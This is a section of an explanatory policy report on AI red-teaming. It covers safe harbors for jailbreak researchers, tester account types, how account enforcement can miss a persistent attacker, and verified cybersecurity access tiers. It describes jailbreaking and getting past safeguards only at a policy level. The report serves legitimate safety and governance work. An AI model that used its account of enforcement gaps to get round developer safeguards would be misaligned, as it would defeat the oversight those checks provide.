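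### Abuse of an exemption

An exemption for testers could attract people who want the material. An offender might pose as a safety researcher, or become one. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. That would exclude impostors with no connection to a developer, and it would be simple to check. It would also exclude independent researchers, who may be more willing to publish unfavorable results, and it would not stop an offender who got hired.

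The British approach has more controls because ministers would approve each tester and could withdraw approval. The UK Government memorandum keeps criminal fines available in case an authorized tester seriously breaks the safety conditions. A fine is a light punishment compared with the ten-year maximum for making indecent images of children. But testers who went beyond their authorization might also lose the defense and face prosecution for the original offense. The regulations should make that explicit, because it would be the stronger deterrent.

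Some harm would remain even if every tester were honest. Testers might have to view the images, and a generated image might resemble a real child whose picture was in the training data. Automated grading, as used in OpenAI's biology tests, could spare some testers from viewing the images. The IWF, which has worked against these images for three decades, still supports testing. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the British plan "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release.

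Pfefferkorn has also met a political objection from some in Congress, who see a safe harbor as a favor to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. Companies would benefit from being able to test without fear of prosecution, but a safe harbor for testing doesn't have to reduce their liability for what their released products do. Congress could even make them more accountable for failures that a lawful test would have found.

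### Should testing be compulsory?

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Careless companies could ignore a voluntary system, while those that took part might have to pay fees.

The case for mandatory testing is stronger here than for the tests of dangerous capabilities that British ministers have resisted making mandatory. Few people dispute what counts as a failure, and no company has a respectable reason to release a model that produces this material. According to the law firm Wiggin, the same Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and that power might be broad enough to require testing without a new statute.

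Compulsory testing would still miss much of the problem, because many offenders use open-source models already in circulation, some of which had images of real abuse in their training data. Testing before release would help most with new models, including open ones. Simple measures of the trend also call for caution. The IWF's reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025, but the number of images and videos in them fell by 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560, while their severity increased.

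Ministers would have to make the section 111 regulations before they could sensibly order a company to run a direct test, because until then the test may be a crime. Jones told the Scottish committee that the defense must stay "operationally responsive" to new technology, but more than five months after the power came into force, there was no sign of a defense for testers.

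## Tester accounts: suspensions, safe harbors and verified access

For most kinds of testing, the immediate risk to testers is losing their account, not being prosecuted. Developers can easily mistake an honest attempt to jailbreak a model for a malicious one. Contracted testers can negotiate an exemption before they start, but independent researchers, who test released models without an agreement, usually have to rely on the developer's public terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre of MIT published with 22 colleagues in March 2024, describes how those terms affected researchers and proposes two remedies.

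### Who lost access, and what others avoided

According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or how the companies would have justified them. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, accounted for the most suspensions. The only named case is that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had reported with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

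Most of the major developers prohibited jailbreaking in their terms of service. They could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and they could sue. Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Cohere, by contrast, allowed deliberate stress testing as long as the tester reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the result.

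Companies enforced these terms unevenly, and OpenAI was often lax. Of the seven developers in the paper's comparison, only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation of an enforcement decision. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, so users suspended by Anthropic had no formal way to contest the decision.

Fear of suspension also influenced what researchers studied. Many waited until others had done similar work without being punished, then kept to the same methods. The paper warns that researchers had an incentive to study milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of more provocative images. Some might share their findings only with close contacts, which would leave the public and other developers uninformed. Much of the research used Meta's Llama 2, partly because anyone could download and test it without risking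 an account.

These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. The sample excludes people who gave up out of fear, so it may understate the deterrent effect. But the authors wanted better access for researchers like themselves, and nobody outside the group could check the anonymous cases.

### A legal promise and a technical one

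The paper proposes two commitments for companies. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within the company's published rules. Without that promise, a company in the United States could sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under a section of copyright law on bypassing technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

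The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and vouch for the researcher's good faith if someone else sued. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves.

A technical safe harbor covers a researcher's account. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, to restore accounts it suspended wrongly, and not to restrict research because the results might embarrass it. In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

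The paper suggests two ways to decide who deserves this protection. In the first, universities and nonprofits would approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to the institution that had approved the researcher. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. In the second approach, the developer would decide only after suspending someone, through an appeals process with public criteria and ideally an independent reviewer.

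### Could attackers pose as researchers?

The paper argues that claiming to do safety research would not be enough to protect attackers, because legal protection would depend on what people do. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection when a court or the company examined their conduct afterwards.

The paper outlines a system in which researchers would register in advance, giving their name, access key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to explore. If the developer's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and suspend the account if there was none. If they found one, they would check whether the institution was recognized, whether the violations fitted the registered plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the developer was still worried, it could suspend the account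 and contact the researcher's supervisor. According to the paper, this should exclude the vast majority of malicious users.

The reply is convincing about lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see how someone behaves before it sues. It is weaker about bans, which prevent harm only if they come before the attacker gets the answer. Once an impostor has a working weapons protocol, the company can't get it back by withdrawing the protection. Registration helps because part of the check happens before the test, but the institution that vouches for a researcher may not see what that person does with the text.

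It would also exclude some of the people the paper set out to protect. Southen is listed as an author without an institution, so an artist in the same position would need to persuade a university or nonprofit to vouch for the work. The paper acknowledges that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) restated the case as a proposal for US policy. It argued that without independent research, nobody knows whether deployed systems pose undiscovered risks, including to national security.

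### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded first. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor for security researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper described this as the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though it was still unclear exactly which activities qualified.

In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. It applies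 only to systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model might not be able to authorize tests of the model itself.

The framework largely corresponds to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. An exemption from the terms of service might prevent a suspension, but HackerOne's announcement includes no promise to keep testers' accounts active or restore suspended ones. The announcement also names no adopters. It mentions Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, which is not evidence that Anthropic has adopted the framework.

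The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the strongest commitment on accounts. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety chapter (on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), signatories commit to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Suspending an account in response to a test would seem a clear case of technical retaliation.

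Evaluators keep this protection if they meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's public disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company can delay publication longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would materially increase the risk. An unfixed universal jailbreak would probably qualify.

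The 30-day limit gives evaluators a firmer right to publish than OpenAI's contract excerpts, which require written approval and set no deadline. The code also bars companies from training models on evaluators' prompts or outputs without permission. But these protections are part of a program that offers free access to released models, and each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account and publishes the result may not count as one.

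The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here.

| Commitment | Who has made it | Whose work it covers | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as of March 2024 | OpenAI | Security researchers and some who study model safety | Legal protection, with an unclear scope |
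| Anthropic's disclosure policy, 2025 | Anthropic | People who find ordinary security flaws | No legal action |
| EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others | Independent external evaluators | No legal or technical retaliation |
| HackerOne's framework, 2026 | No adopter named at launch | Good-faith researchers testing the adopter's own AI systems | No legal action and limited exemptions from terms of service |

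Anthropic has signed the EU code, but the safe harbor in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. The company still invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Researchers who do so reveal that they got around the safeguards, with no promise that they will keep their accounts. Anthropic may never have punished anyone for such a report, but the policy does not prevent it from doing so.

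Even for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the same wording that the 2024 paper criticized, though it presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. In its older safe harbor for security research, HackerOne refers both sides to common best practices when they disagree.

In its public bug bounty, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until they have its written confirmation. However, its disclosure policy lets researchers warn other companies about similar flaws in their services, and Anthropic promises never to try to restrict this. Under OpenAI's published contract clauses, an assessor who found a flaw in an unreleased model would need permission to warn other companies about it.

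### Exempted, flagged and ordinary accounts

Contracted testers face a different problem, because the developer knows who they are and has to decide how far to treat them like everyone else. The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues compares four kinds of access that OpenAI might give outside red teamers:

| What the red team tests | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Gives an early view of its abilities | Harder to use, and unlike the eventual product |
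| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Tests trained refusals | Still unlike the product |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Tests some of the outer defenses too | May lack policy enforcement, detection and response |
| Released product | Includes every safeguard, with policy enforcement | The public already has it |

Only tests of the released product are sure to include account enforcement. An outside team can therefore report before release that a model's safeguards held up, even though no one has tested whether the company would notice and ban a persistent attacker. Testers can check this after release, but by then real attackers also have access to the model.

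Developers can set up a tester's account in three ways. An exempted account is marked so that authorized testing never leads to a suspension. OpenAI did something similar when it switched off bans for the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic gave some bounty participants a reserved model name that could serve the same purpose. Monitoring stays on for a flagged account, as it did for Anthropic's own red teamers, and records violations, but staff check who the tester is before they act. The registration system in the 2024 paper works this way. With an ordinary account, the developer lets its systems suspend the account and restores it afterwards.

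Suppose a tester plans 400 attempts on a released model. The 310th would produce a universal jailbreak, but the developer's systems would suspend an ordinary account after the 120th.

| Account | What the test finds | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted, with monitoring off | A universal jailbreak after 310 attempts | Whether the developer would have stopped it |
| Flagged but not suspended | The same jailbreak, and a suspension due after 120 attempts | What an attacker would have done after losing the account |
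| Ordinary, restored on appeal | A suspension after 120 attempts | Whether the other safeguards would have failed later |

The same product looks insecure when tested from an exempted account and safe when tested from an ordinary one. A test report should specify which kind of account the tester had, since readers could otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

Testing from an ordinary account is realistic but inefficient for finding jailbreaks. If each attempt independently carries a 1% chance of suspension, only about 4% of testers will reach the 310th attempt. A quick appeal would help, but the 2024 paper gives 30 days as an example of a fair timeline. OpenAI's biology campaign against GPT-5 lasted ten days, so a tester suspended on the third day could win the appeal and still miss the rest of the test.

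A flagged account avoids most of these problems and seems the best default, but it has weaknesses. If the staff who review flags know which accounts belong to testers, the test doesn't show how quickly they would respond to a stranger. Flagging also requires the developer to inspect the conversations and usually to keep some of them, which conflicts with zero data retention. And although this tester would have lost the account at the 120th attempt, another person might lose it after more attempts or fewer.

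A final round of testing with ordinary accounts, which OpenAI could have added to AISI's test, would measure enforcement without delaying the search for jailbreaks. The rules of engagement could protect honest testers from a long suspension by naming someone outside the enforcement team who can restore an account within hours.

### Verified access for cybersecurity

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering another kind of special account, for people who use AI to test other systems. A request for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may look the same whether it comes from a security professional or a criminal, so the companies check who the user is and relax some safeguards for those they approve.

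OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic started more cautiously. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. About 40 organizations were given access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The same month, OpenAI added new levels of verification, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model.

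The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company would extend its Cyber Verification Program, until then limited to its Opus and Sonnet models, to Mythos. OpenAI now runs its program under the name Daybreak. The main tiers are described by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

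| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, companies and governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Businesses, not individuals |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations |
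| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users |

The effect of an access tier depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model, requires separate approval. Reduced refusals are off until users turn them on. OpenAI's earlier arrangement for GPT-5.5 had three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive cyber model for specialized work.

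Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. Both companies warn that approved users may still run into refusals for legitimate work.

### Identity checks and who they exclude

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, stronger login protection and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026, to meet these requirements. Verification includes a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks perform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic also asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

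Organizations must provide more evidence to be approved for more dangerous work. A security testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can provide a redacted report or similar proof of recent work. Applicants must also attest to security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, as NIST's guidance would require.

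For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization together with the US government. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026), the company may refuse an organization if someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are sensible, but they may put a capable foreign testing firm at a disadvantage for reasons it can do little about.

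Identity checks partly answer the objection about impostors. They make it harder to fake a researcher's identity and easier to trace misuse, but a real professional can still act maliciously. Anthropic therefore requires data retention so that it can monitor approved users, except at organizations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. The stored data may include details of unfixed flaws, which would make it attractive to thieves. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

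Verified testers can still lose access. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue after discovering a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The 2024 paper had asked for decisions with reasons and, ideally, an independent appeal. Neither company's help pages offer an independent appeal.

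### Working exploits and unpatched flaws

A verified user may end up with a working exploit for software that thousands of other organizations use. Anthropic initially required participants in Project Glasswing to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Participants could protect their own systems but could not warn other organizations whose systems had the same flaw, and critics said this left smaller organizations exposed.

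Anthropic changed the rule about six weeks after announcing the project. On May 18, it said users could share threat information with others who might be exposed, Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports. Users still have to allow enough time for a patch and leave out details an attacker could use, according to Quartz (2026). By then, large US banks with access to Mythos were sharing findings with community and regional banks that lacked access.

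The change was an improvement, but the two conditions can conflict with the purpose of a warning. To protect itself, a small bank may need to know exactly which component is vulnerable, but the same information could help an attacker find the flaw. If a temporary protective measure exists, a participant could share it first and give the technical explanation after the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles for flaws that Anthropic discovers itself, but these don't govern what verified customers find. Anthropic's verification program permits bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure within the program's rules. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs further approval. Under the usual arrangement, its clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw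 output. This limits how many people handle a dangerous answer.

OpenAI lets people use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to resell or share access. Its help pages set no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw and no limit on how long a user may keep a working exploit. The agreements customers accept may cover both.

Neither program gives users permission to attack the developer's safeguards. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity protections for approved users. Its usage policy and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, still apply in full. A verified penetration tester who tried to jailbreak Claude into answering questions about pathogens would have no more protection from a ban than anyone else.
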